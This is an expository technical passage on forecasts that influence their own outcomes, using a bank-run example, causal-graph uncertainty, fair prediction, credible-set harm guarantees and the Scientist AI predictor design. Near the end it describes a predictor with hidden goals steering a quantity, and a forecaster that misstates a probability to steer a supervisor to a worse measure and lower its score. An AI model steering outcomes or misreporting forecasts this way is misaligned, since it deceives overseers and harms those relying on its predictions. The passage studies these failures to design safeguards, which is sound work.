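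This does not contradict CADY's small gain from averaging, because De Haan and colleagues chose their graph after experiments had shown which one worked, whereas CADY's probabilities came from the training data alone. The search did depend on how the observations were arranged, and rewards fell when the researchers mixed one task's variables together so that no single input matched a single cause. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) disputes that each cause needs its own input and models the observed components directly.

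Passive data would not have been enough to identify the causes of the expert's actions on the first control task. Once de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous state and action, each of three variables they checked carried less than 0.03 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the irrelevant variable carried the most. A standard discovery method would have ruled out all three as causes, because the previous state and action already determined the current state and its variables never varied independently of them. A bank that always publishes 0.6X creates the same problem.

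Copying this search directly would be a mistake for the bank, because rewarding each graph for the accuracy of its published forecasts would select the graph without the arrow. That graph's forecasts partly fulfil themselves, as in the retraining example. The search would have to score each graph on how well it predicts withdrawals after forecasts chosen at random, including the default forecast.

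## Requiring safety in every plausible graph

A designer can also have the system keep a credible set, meaning the graphs or models whose posterior probability is high enough to take seriously, and accept an action only if it meets the requirement in every one of them, regardless of their relative probabilities. In the earlier lending example, averaging favoured lending because the graph in which depositors react had a probability of only 4%. A bank that includes this graph in its credible set keeps its cash instead.

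For a path-cutting objective, the published forecast must match the path-cut target, exactly or within a tolerance, whichever plausible graph is true. The closest worked-out precedent is research on fair prediction, where designers cut the influence of race or sex on a prediction even though experts disagree about the causal model.

### Fair prediction under competing causal models

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it would give a person the same prediction had their protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. In the paper's model, income is 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a term specific to the person. A local with an income of 0.9 therefore has a personal term of 0.2. With the same personal term, an immigrant would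 have an income of 0.7. The predictor is fair to this taxpayer if it gives the same fraud probability at both incomes.

The result depends on the graph, which may be missing an arrow, as in the bank example. If the model lacks the arrow from nationality to income, the taxpayer's income stays at 0.9 after the change, and every predictor based on income passes the test.

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, asked how to train a predictor when several causal models are plausible. Requiring exact fairness in all of them greatly restricts the predictor. Suppose a second expert thinks that being a local adds 0.3 to income. The taxpayer's income as an immigrant is then 0.6, so the predictor must give the same prediction at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Each further model adds another constraint, and in the limit only a constant prediction satisfies them all.

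They therefore allow the prediction to change by up to a tolerance ε. Where a model has hidden variables, so that the counterfactual is uncertain, the change has to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Training minimises

average prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average of max(0, |change in prediction| − ε)).

The second part counts only the excess over the tolerance, weighted by λ. Minimizing the sum alone would allow a large violation in one model if it brought small improvements in the others. To prevent this, Russell and colleagues try a range of values for λ and keep the smallest one for which the requirement holds in every model. In their experiments, they counted the requirement as holding if 95% of people in both models were within the tolerance.

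They tested the method on two datasets, with two causal models for each. One dataset covered more than 20,000 students at 163 US law schools, and they used it to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. In one model, each score depended on race and its own noise term, while in the other a hidden variable for knowledge affected all the scores. The predictor became less accurate as the tolerance shrank. The other task was to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. For this task, one model had arrows that the other lacked. Even with a small δ, the predictors clearly beat a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained predictor as ε grew.

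A predictor can therefore still be useful when it is required to be fair under two competing causal models. Nobody knows whether those predictors were actually fair, because the true causal model is unknown for both datasets.

Russell and colleagues also considered averaging over models but rejected it, because an average of predictors that are each fair in their own model can be unfair in every model. Suppose race affects only exam scores in one model and only earlier grades in the other. The fair predictor for the first model uses grades, and the fair predictor for the second uses exam scores. Their average uses both, so race influences it whichever model is true. They add that regulators may want a bound on the worst case, which an average doesn't give.

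### Combining experts' graphs

*Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) merges the experts' graphs first and builds one predictor from the result. It relies on the fact that a predictor is counterfactually fair if none of its inputs is the protected attribute or lies downstream of it. The method deletes those variables and holds a vote on each arrow, and the order of these two steps matters a great deal.

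In the paper's example, two professors draw graphs for choosing PhD students. Alice and Bob both think that gender affects job experience. Only Alice thinks that gender also affects which department a student came from, which in turn affects the final mark. The vote keeps an arrow only if both professors drew it.

| Order | Variables deleted | Inputs left for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, then vote | gender, job experience, department, mark | cover letter |
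| Vote, then delete | gender, job experience | department, mark, cover letter |

(Age drops out in both cases because only Bob used it as an input.)

Deleting first takes account of an arrow that only one expert drew, but it also lets one unreliable expert remove almost every input. Voting first keeps more inputs, but if Alice is right, gender still influences the predictor through the department and the mark. A majority vote on a forecast's influence path would have the same defect as choosing the single most probable graph, since the vote would discard a minority arrow before anyone could cut it.

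Votes on arrows can also produce loops. If three experts draw X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X and Z → X → Y, each of the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X gets two of the three votes, and together they form a loop. Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2014 that this is unavoidable with three or more variables, unless the rule restricts which graphs the experts may submit, follows one expert throughout, or does not judge every arrow impartially on its own votes. Zennaro and Ivanovska take the last option by adding arrows in order of their distance from the prediction and skipping any that would close a loop.

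Zennaro and Ivanovska's companion paper, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), uses the vote-first graph to compute scores. Each professor's model computes an expected score from the remaining inputs alone, and the department averages the two scores. For a woman and a man with otherwise identical records, Alice's original model gave 4.72 and 2.72, and Bob's gave 3.34 and 2.84. When the models used only the remaining inputs, both applicants scored 3.02 in Alice's model and 2.31 in Bob's.

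That test is weak because the two applicants had the same department and mark, so any predictor that ignored gender and job experience would have scored them equally. In Alice's equations, changing an applicant's gender can also change the department and therefore the mark, and the comparison leaves this out.

### Worst cases over learned graphs

More recent methods learn the candidate graphs from data. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, starts from a partly learned graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. The method lists the possible sets of direct causes of the protected attribute. For each one, it derives a set of variables to adjust for when estimating the attribute's effect on the prediction. If the partial graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes, at least one of these adjustment sets is right for the true graph. Training then reduces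 the largest estimated unfairness across the adjustment sets, whereas Russell and colleagues add up the unfairness over models. To make the partial graph easier to learn, Chikahara uses arrows between groups of variables instead of single variables.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same idea to actions. It studies recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change to be accepted. In its opening example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The least demanding action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly more demanding action that sets both savings and debt works under both. The method fits a model to each candidate graph and looks for the least demanding action that succeeds in all of them, with a margin for uncertainty about the mechanisms. If it finds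 none, it returns "no action found". A relaxed version requires success only in graphs that make up a given share of the total weight.

They tested both versions on simulated chains of 20 variables, with the true graph always among the 20 candidates.

| | Must work in every graph | Must work in 80% of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| People offered an action, out of 1,000 | 341 | 436 |
| Actions that really succeeded | 251 | 184 |
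| Success rate | 74% | 42% |

The relaxed rule made more offers but produced fewer successes in total. It accepts actions that fail in four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph can be one of those four. All 436 actions passed a second check on fresh samples from the fitted models, so that check did not detect the problem.

The strict rule still failed about a quarter of the time, even though the true graph was in the set. The researchers had fitted each graph's mechanisms to only 128 records, and a third of the strict rule's actions failed the fresh check. Including the true graph is therefore not enough if the strengths of each graph's arrows are only roughly estimated. The bank's set has to cover a range of strengths, as well as graphs with and without F → Y.

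Requiring safety in every plausible graph can also leave no action to recommend. In a partly simulated loan study, Li and colleagues found an action that worked in every candidate graph for 94% of applicants when there were four graphs and 92% when there were eight. When applicants could no longer raise their savings directly, the figures fell to 20% and 2%. How often such an action exists depends at least as much on the available actions as on the number of graphs.

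Testing many graphs can be less cautious than it looks if they all leave out the same arrow. Valério and colleagues audit a finished classifier by resampling the data 100 times, learning graphs from each resample and running a counterfactual test in every graph. The test measures the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if their protected attribute changed. On simulated data, with the attribute required to come first in time, the audit used 109 graphs and estimated this share at 58% for a simple classifier, with an interval from 50% to 67%. They then forbade the arrow from the attribute to one of the features. With the same kind of classifier and the same data, the audit now used 209 graphs and estimated the share at 0.4%, with an interval from 0% to 7%. The second audit had nearly twice as many graphs and a narrower interval, but every graph left out the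 forbidden arrow.

### Where forecasts differ from protected attributes

Fair prediction aims to cut the influence of a person's attribute, which existed before the predictor and which the predictor can't change. The influence to cut in the bank case comes from the forecast itself, which changes the problem in several ways.

A path-cut forecast has to match a target that differs between graphs. For example, if the candidate targets at X = 1 are 0.78 and 0.60, no forecast can match both, so the designer has to accept a tolerance from the start. Fair prediction avoids this problem because a fair predictor only has to ignore the protected attribute, and a constant prediction does so in every graph.

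The records also differ. Fairness methods use the variation among people of different sexes with similar qualifications, but a deterministic forecaster never publishes two different forecasts for the same X. The bank knows exactly which inputs produced each forecast, so it doesn't need Chikahara's search for the attribute's possible causes, but that knowledge doesn't supply the missing variation.

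The accuracy term in Russell and colleagues' training objective also becomes a hazard, because it draws predictions towards recorded outcomes, and the bank's recorded withdrawals include depositors' reactions to earlier forecasts. Suppose the candidate targets for X = 1 are 0.78, 0.60 and 0.42, and the tolerance is 0.25, so that any forecast from 0.53 to 0.67 is within tolerance of all three. Withdrawals in the old records average 0.78, so the accuracy term selects 0.67, the permitted forecast that includes the most influence. A larger tolerance would let it select a forecast even closer to 0.78. It is safer to drop the accuracy term and choose the minimax forecast, the one whose largest distance from any candidate target is smallest.

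### The minimax forecast and the edge of the set

For the forecaster that has always published exactly 0.6X, a candidate with influence b fits the records if the direct effect of weakness is 0.78 − 0.6b, which is also the candidate's path-cut slope. The minimax slope is halfway between the highest and lowest of these slopes.

| Candidate strengths of F → Y | Path-cut slopes | Minimax slope | Largest possible error |
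|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.78, 0.60, 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0, 0.3, 1.2 | 0.78, 0.60, 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.78, 0.42, 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| everything from 0 to 1.3 | 0.78 down to 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The first row gives the correct answer, 0.60, but only because the designer happened to centre the candidates on the true influence of 0.3. In the second row, the set still includes the true influence, but replacing 0.6 with 1.2 moves the answer to 0.42. In the last row, the designer assumes only that weakness doesn't attract deposits and that alarming forecasts don't calm depositors. These assumptions are sensible, but they lead to a worse forecast than the narrower guess did.

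Under a minimax rule, the answer depends only on the two extreme candidates, and a candidate's probability has no effect once the candidate is in the set. Deciding where the set ends therefore matters as much as any estimate inside it. If the designer averaged instead, giving a 1% probability to a strength of 1.2 would move a slope of 0.60 by only about 0.005.

The choice matters again when the system retrains. Suppose it keeps the same candidate strengths, with midpoint m, and refits on only the newest records. If the current slope is c, withdrawals have a slope of 0.6 + 0.3c. Each candidate subtracts its own b times c, so the minimax rule subtracts m times c:

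next slope = 0.6 + (0.3 − m) × current slope.

With m = 0.3, the slope stays at 0.60 and earlier forecasts have no effect on later ones. With m = 0, which is the model without the arrow, the slope climbs to 0.857 as before. With m = 0.6, the slope settles near 0.46, as it did when forecasts were self-defeating, because too much caution reverses the sign of past forecasts' influence instead of removing it.

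### A guarantee for the worst plausible theory

A designer therefore needs a principled rule for which candidates to keep. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member sees, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the right member's.

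In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the rule ranks them from most to least probable under the posterior. For a number α between 0 and 1, the credible set I^α contains each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If five theories have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and α is 0.05, the set contains the first three. The fourth is narrowly excluded because 4% is less than 0.05 × 99%.

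Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory i\*, and let δ be the risk of failure that the designer will accept. The guarantee is that if

α < δ × P(i\*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm given by any theory in I^α.

The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, this quantity doesn't rise on average with each observation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect a profit. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise buying the stock and waiting would be profitable on average. In the same way, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Any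 theory with a posterior of at least α belongs to the set, so if α is at most δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the maximum over the set is at least the true theory's value.

The argument holds even if the other theories remain probable, so it allows for observationally equivalent ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent records from a fixed process. It selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and gives a valid bound once there are enough records. This rule assumes that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations, because its proof depends on the posterior converging on the true theory.

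That never happens with equivalent theories, because the data don't change their relative probability. Suppose the bank gives 96% to a theory in which depositors ignore forecasts and lending has a 10% chance of causing harm, and 4% to an equivalent theory in which depositors react and the chance is 90%. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.096 and 0.036, so the simpler rule picks the first theory and reports 10%. If depositors do react, that estimate is wrong, and more data won't correct it. The credible-set rule with any α up to 0.04 keeps both theories and reports 90%.

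Equivalent theories can also suddenly start to disagree. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe one theory in which a variable marks harm that has occurred, and another in which it marks harm that someone has recorded. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, both stay in the set, so a system could avoid tampering with the records even though its data contain no example of tampering. Similarly, the bank's candidates agree while the forecaster publishes 0.6X, but make different predictions as soon as it publishes anything else.

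### What the guarantee requires of the bank

The harm probability can be any function of the theory and the situation, so the bank can define harm as a forecast that misses the path-cut target by more than some tolerance. If the forecast is within the tolerance under every theory in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is within the tolerance in reality.

Choosing α is harder, because the right value depends on the prior probability of the true theory. With a risk of 5% and a prior of 10% for the true theory, α has to be below 0.005. The sparse prior for 20 variables, described earlier, multiplies the odds of a single arrow by 1/20 and those of a three-arrow chain by 1/8,000. If the rest of the graph were certain and the alternatives otherwise equally likely, α would have to be below about 0.0024 for the single arrow and below about 0.000006 for the chain. With a prior that favours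 simple graphs, the designer therefore has to keep very improbable graphs or give up the guarantee for the paths that matter.

The theorem also requires a list of separate theories, each with a positive prior. In a continuous range of strengths, every exact value has a probability of zero, so the designer has to divide the range into steps, and finer steps make P(i\*) smaller. If the true strength lies between two steps, the true theory isn't in the set.

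Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. If a theory has a posterior of 0.5%, 200 independent samples from the posterior have a 37% chance of missing it. Leaving it out hardly changes an average over theories, but a maximum may depend on it entirely.

An honest set is also very wide for the forecaster that always published 0.6X. In the graph with the arrow, the 95% range for the path-cut slope ran from −0.43 to 1.58. The midpoint, about 0.58, is close to the right answer, but the largest possible error is about 1, so the guarantee gives almost no information about a bank with X = 1.

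Experiments narrow the set. After 10,000 forecasts with added noise, the 95% range for b is roughly 0.1 to 0.5, which gives path-cut slopes from 0.72 to 0.48. The graph without the arrow still has a probability of 9%, so its slope of 0.78 stays in the set. The minimax slope is then 0.63, with an error of at most 0.15. After 20,000 cases the probability of that graph is 0.2%, and a designer with α = 0.005 finally drops it. The minimax slope becomes 0.60 and the largest error about 0.08. (These ranges leave out improbable strengths that a strict reading of the theorem would keep.)

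### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated gambling task called a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of counted features that equal 1, and each reward includes random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent at first treats them as equally likely.

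An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode. Seeking high rewards therefore conflicts with the agent's safety. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a cut-off C. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

| Guardrail | How it estimates harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
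| Cheating | uses the true theory | almost no deaths at a low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | averages over the posterior | no deaths at a low C; at a higher C, frequent deaths and usually less reward than cheating |
| Credible set, α near 1 | highest estimate in a small set | rejects few arms; frequent deaths |
| Credible set, α near 0 | highest estimate in a large set | rejects almost every arm; few deaths, little reward |
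| Single cautious theory | largest posterior × harm | about as conservative as the credible set with a low α |

With intermediate values of α, the credible-set guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. So in this task, taking the worst case had a clear advantage over averaging only at settings where the agent did almost nothing.

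The guarantee holds only at such extreme settings. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 5% risk requires α below about 0.00005, and any α above about 0.001 has no guarantee. In a separate run without guardrails, when α was large, the highest estimate in the set exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of those overestimates were for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the highest estimate was usually too low when α was large.

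Limiting the risk of each forecast doesn't limit the risk of the whole series, which is a problem for a forecaster that publishes every month. Even the cheating guardrail has this problem. An action with a 10% chance of harm passes a cut-off of 0.1, but 25 such actions in a row have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions could help rule out these theories. For the bank, the equivalent would be an experiment in which a person publishes various forecasts and records that nothing bad followed.

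### Declining to forecast

When the candidates disagree too much, the system can decline to answer, as the method of Li and colleagues does. Suppose the bank tolerates an error of 0.1 and uses the candidate strengths 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The minimax forecast can be wrong by 0.18 times the size of X, so the system publishes only if X lies between −0.56 and 0.56. If X has a normal distribution, the system publishes for 42% of banks. With the strengths 0, 0.6 and 1.2, it publishes for 22%.

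This rule withholds forecasts for the weakest banks, which are the ones a supervisor most wants to know about. Withholding a forecast can also influence depositors, because the decision to withhold it depends on X. A depositor who knows the rule, and knows that the bank isn't unusually strong, can conclude from the missing forecast that the bank is unusually weak.

To prevent this, the decision to stay silent must not depend on X. The system could use the width of the credible set to decide whether to publish for every bank or for none, or it could choose at random which banks get no forecast. If the default forecast is "no forecast", complete silence is safe in every candidate graph, because depositors then receive what the path-cutting objective assumes. Complete silence is useless as a forecast, but the withdrawals that follow are good evidence for later forecasts.

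### Using only inputs that forecasts cannot have changed

A less drastic option is to restrict the inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) sorts variables by whether they are downstream of the protected attribute in every plausible graph, in some, or in none. One of its two methods trains a predictor only on variables that are downstream in none of the graphs. This can leave too few inputs for good accuracy, so the other method also uses variables that are downstream in some graphs, which allows some unfairness.

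For the bank, the variables to avoid are those that earlier forecasts may have changed. The weakness index X may be one of them, because an alarming forecast last month could have caused withdrawals that left the bank weaker this month. The bank's share price may be another. Regional unemployment is probably safe, and so is anything the bank recorded before the first forecast appeared.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose the safe inputs explain half the variance of X. The best forecast from them then has a mean squared error of 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.18 against the path-cut target 0.6X, whereas ignoring the influence gave an error of only 0.032. The restriction is therefore justified only if removing the forecaster's influence over its own later inputs is worth the lost accuracy.

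Safe inputs don't fully achieve that either, because forecasts also affect the outcomes used for training. In fair prediction, changing a person's attribute after the predictor is trained doesn't change the safe inputs, so the prediction stays the same. But the bank's system keeps learning, so even if no forecast ever changes X, each refit can still learn from depositors' reactions to earlier forecasts, as in the retraining example. The designer also has to restrict the training outcomes to withdrawals that followed the default forecast.

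## When the true graph is not among the candidates

The credible-set bound requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If the designer's candidates all leave out the arrow F → Y, that probability is zero and the bound does not apply. The problem is not visible in the posterior, because its probabilities still add up to 100% and, with more data, usually concentrate on the candidates that best predict the records, even though every candidate is wrong.

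### Where the posterior goes

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a candidate's predictions are from the truth. It is the average log ratio of the true probability to the candidate's probability, taken over data from the true process, and it is zero if the candidate predicts the data as well as the truth does. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that when the records are independent draws from a fixed process, the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest relative entropy. Each new record changes the log odds between two candidates, on average, by the difference in their relative entropies, so even a small difference is decisive after enough records. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the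 concentration result needs further technical assumptions.

A variant of the bank example shows how confidence can grow while the cut stays wrong. Suppose the forecaster also looks at regional unemployment U, which has no direct effect on withdrawals Y, and publishes F = 0.6X + 0.4U. Withdrawals are still Y = 0.6X + 0.3F + noise, which equals 0.78X + 0.12U + noise. X and U are standardised and unrelated, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The designer considers two graphs, equally likely at first. One has only X → Y, and the other also has U → Y. Neither allows F → Y.

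The table uses the earlier approximation for the evidence in favour of an arrow, and assumes that the estimated strengths equal their long-run values.

| Records | Probability of the false arrow U → Y | Standard error of the slope on X | Error in the path-cut slope on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 99.998% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

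The posterior puts almost all its probability on the graph in which unemployment causes withdrawals. Because this graph has no arrow out of F for the system to cut, the system returns 0.78X + 0.12U instead of 0.6X. The graph predicts the records perfectly, with a relative entropy of zero, so a statistician who had only these records would find nothing wrong with it. Its relative entropy is about 0.023 for withdrawals after a default forecast of 0, but the records contain no such withdrawals.

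*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* tested this directly by comparing several candidate rules for how neurons connect, after removing the rule that had generated the data. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining rules, apparently those most similar to the missing one. The rules that received zero probability were almost all very different from the true one, so the posterior was still useful for rejecting bad candidates. The bank's posterior would likewise reject a graph in which weakness has no connection to withdrawals. But the posterior measures similarity by fit to the recorded data, and two models can fit that data equally well while giving completely different predictions of what would happen under a different forecast.

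### When forecasts shape the data

A bank's records change with its forecasts, so they don't come from a fixed process. Economists have studied the same difficulty, for example in firms that estimate demand for their product but leave out competitors' prices. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for such learners. At this point, the learner acts optimally given a belief, and that belief fits the data produced by the action at least as well as any other the learner considers possible. The retraining example ends at a point like this. Among models without the arrow, the one with a slope of 0.857 best fits the withdrawals that follow when the bank publishes 0.857X.

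Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the posterior eventually concentrates on the best fit to the learner's whole history of actions, weighted by how often it took each one. Old records therefore slow the drift. If the bank refits every month on all its records instead of only the newest, its slope is about 0.842 after a year and 0.854 after ten years. It still ends at 0.857. (In other problems the actions never settle at all, though their long-run frequencies sometimes do.)

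### Reserving probability for the unknown

A designer who suspects that the list of graphs is incomplete could reserve, say, 5% probability for "something else". But Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by how well they predicted the data, and "something else" makes no specific predictions. If the designer gives it vague ones, its probability soon falls close to zero. Suppose it predicts withdrawals with the right average but twice the true spread. Each record then lowers its log odds relative to a candidate that fits by about 0.32 on average, and after ten records its probability has typically fallen from 5% to 0.2%. The designer could instead fix its probability at 5%, but then no data could change it, and it would still have no path-cut forecast to include in an average.

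Reserving probability for particular arrows is more useful. A model with 20 variables has 380 possible arrows, but only 19 of them start at the forecast. The designer can exempt those 19 from the sparse prior's penalty and keep the rest of the graph sparse. This works only if the model has a variable for what people saw. If a draft forecast leaks to large depositors before publication, the missing arrow starts at what those depositors saw, which the bank never recorded.

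The system may not learn the strength of an arrow even when the right arrow is among the candidates. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) finds that when learners' candidates include the truth, the true parameters are typically one of many equilibrium beliefs. A learner that keeps taking one action needs to be right only about the outcome of that action.

The bank has the same problem. Suppose the system fits Y = aX + bF and publishes its path-cut forecast, aX. Withdrawals then have a slope of 0.6 + 0.3a, and the estimates fit them perfectly if a + ba = 0.6 + 0.3a, which gives

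a = 0.6/(0.7 + b).

Assuming the true influence, b = 0.3, gives the correct slope of 0.6. Assuming b = 0 gives 0.857 and assuming b = 1.3 gives 0.3, yet each assumption fits the records it produces. The reserved arrow therefore has to be combined with some variation in the forecasts.

### Latent variables

Adding latent variables, which stand for things that nobody recorded, can also help, depending on their arrows. For example, if the model has a latent variable for depositors' mood, with arrows from the forecast to mood and from mood to withdrawals, then it contains the influence path, and the objective can cut that path at the arrow from the forecast to mood.

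A latent mood variable makes the model's error harder to detect if, in the model, mood can affect withdrawals but the forecast can't affect mood. When the slope of withdrawals rises between refits, a model with one fixed slope fits the new records poorly, which is a useful warning. A model with the mood variable can fit them well by attributing the rise to depositors who happened to become more sensitive that month, so there is no warning.

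### Checking after the rule changes

*The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a review of Bayesian methods in US drug regulation, warns that a misspecified model can produce overconfident posteriors. It recommends safeguards such as comparing the model's predictions with the observed data, trying alternative models, and validating the model against independent data.

In the bank example, independent data from the same forecaster would fit the wrong model just as well as the old records do. So the designer has to change the published rule, as in the earlier experiments, ideally to the default forecast of 0, and check whether the model's predictions still hold.

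In the unemployment example, this check would also give a clue to the cause. The slope on unemployment drops from 0.12 to zero as soon as the bank stops publishing forecasts that use it, whereas a real effect of unemployment would continue. But the failed check doesn't add the missing arrow, and unless the designer changes the list of graphs, the next update only refits the slopes to the new records.

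### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All of these remedies try to get the right path into the model. Bengio and colleagues take a different approach with their predictor design, Scientist AI, which is meant to ensure that training never rewards a predictor for influencing the world, whether or not the model includes the correct path. The design has three stages.

1. **Sort the data.** Software separates facts from reports. A measurement enters the dataset as a fact. A newspaper's claim that a bank is weak enters only as the fact that the newspaper made the claim.
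2. **Train the predictor.** A neural network learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, given the fixed dataset. For each reported claim, the system must include the truth of that claim as a latent variable. This encourages the network to explain what people say instead of imitating it.
3. **Decide what to publish.** Separate software, called the scaffold, asks the predictor how much publishing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with publishing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

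The predictor treats its published forecasts as interventions. Neither its training nor the choice between saved versions may depend on what happened after deployment, so the predictor isn't selected for influencing outcomes. Designers can enforce these rules by controlling which data reach the training process, without needing to know how depositors react.

Bengio and colleagues also propose a stricter mathematical condition, consequence-invariance. If possible futures are rearranged in a way that changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way.

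The paper's example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. Any published probability of an upward step between ¼ and ¾ becomes the true one, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor with hidden goals could steer the number to 5 by making upward steps more likely below 5 and downward steps more likely above it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards 5 on the positive side must be matched by an equal pull towards −5 on the negative side. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges that the condition is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour.

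### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups predictors by their training loss, and the bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. Neither number can be computed directly in practice.

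Bengio and colleagues argue that the initial share is tiny when a harm requires many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot can cause severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approves it at 10,000 separate points. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. A bank run needs much less coordination. In the earlier newspaper example, publishing 0.9 instead of 0.1 is enough to cause one, and either forecast would come true if published.

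The overall argument rests on several further assumptions:

- at least one correct causal model is among the candidates, and every candidate has a positive prior probability;
- the dataset becomes informative enough about the true causal structure as it grows;
- future events follow mechanisms that were already at work in the past;
- the guarded system would be safe enough if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

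They defend the first assumption by allowing any causal model that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that strongly favours short descriptions. This makes the candidates much less likely to omit an influence path entirely, but a complicated path can start with a very low probability. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit of description, and the path takes 100 bits to describe. With the small random variations in the bank's original forecasts, each record provides on average only about 0.00065 bits of evidence for F → Y, so it would take about 154,000 records to offset the path's low prior.

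The paper limits its safety argument to goals that arise inside the predictor. The argument excludes misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm rather than by actual harm. The paper says that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems".

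A missing influence path is a hazard of this kind. If the posterior gives F → Y almost no probability, publishing a forecast appears to add almost nothing to the risk of a bank run, so the scaffold lets every forecast through. No predictor counts as dangerous under the theorem's definition, so the bound holds but offers no protection.

The scaffold also has to choose among self-fulfilling answers, using the explicit, audited criteria. It may choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm when several would come true, and can publish the one with the smallest mismatch if none would. In the newspaper example, choosing 0.1 over 0.9 largely decides whether there is a run, so someone has to take responsibility for the criteria. Using explicit criteria is still much better than leaving the choice to whatever a network happened to learn.

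But the scaffold can choose only among the answers the predictor's model reveals. If the newspaper has always published 0.9, runs have followed nine times in ten. A predictor without the arrow gives 0.9 whatever the newspaper publishes next. That answer passes the consistency test, so the scaffold does not detect that 0.1 was also available. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect their outcomes and adding the results to the training data. That might teach the predictor that forecasts can matter, though the predictor would still need evidence about depositors.

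### Scoring only the forecaster's error

Scoring rules can also reduce the incentive to manipulate outcomes. Boeken and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that fits a bank supervisor. Suppose one measure to calm depositors works 50% of the time and another works 25%. The forecaster gives a probability of success for each, and the supervisor uses the measure with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, its average squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives the better measure a 20% chance, the supervisor uses the worse one and the forecaster's error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because the supervisor doesn't use the measure it was about.

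If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the outcome's unpredictability, which the forecaster reduced by steering the supervisor to the worse measure. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees correct forecasts in such settings, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

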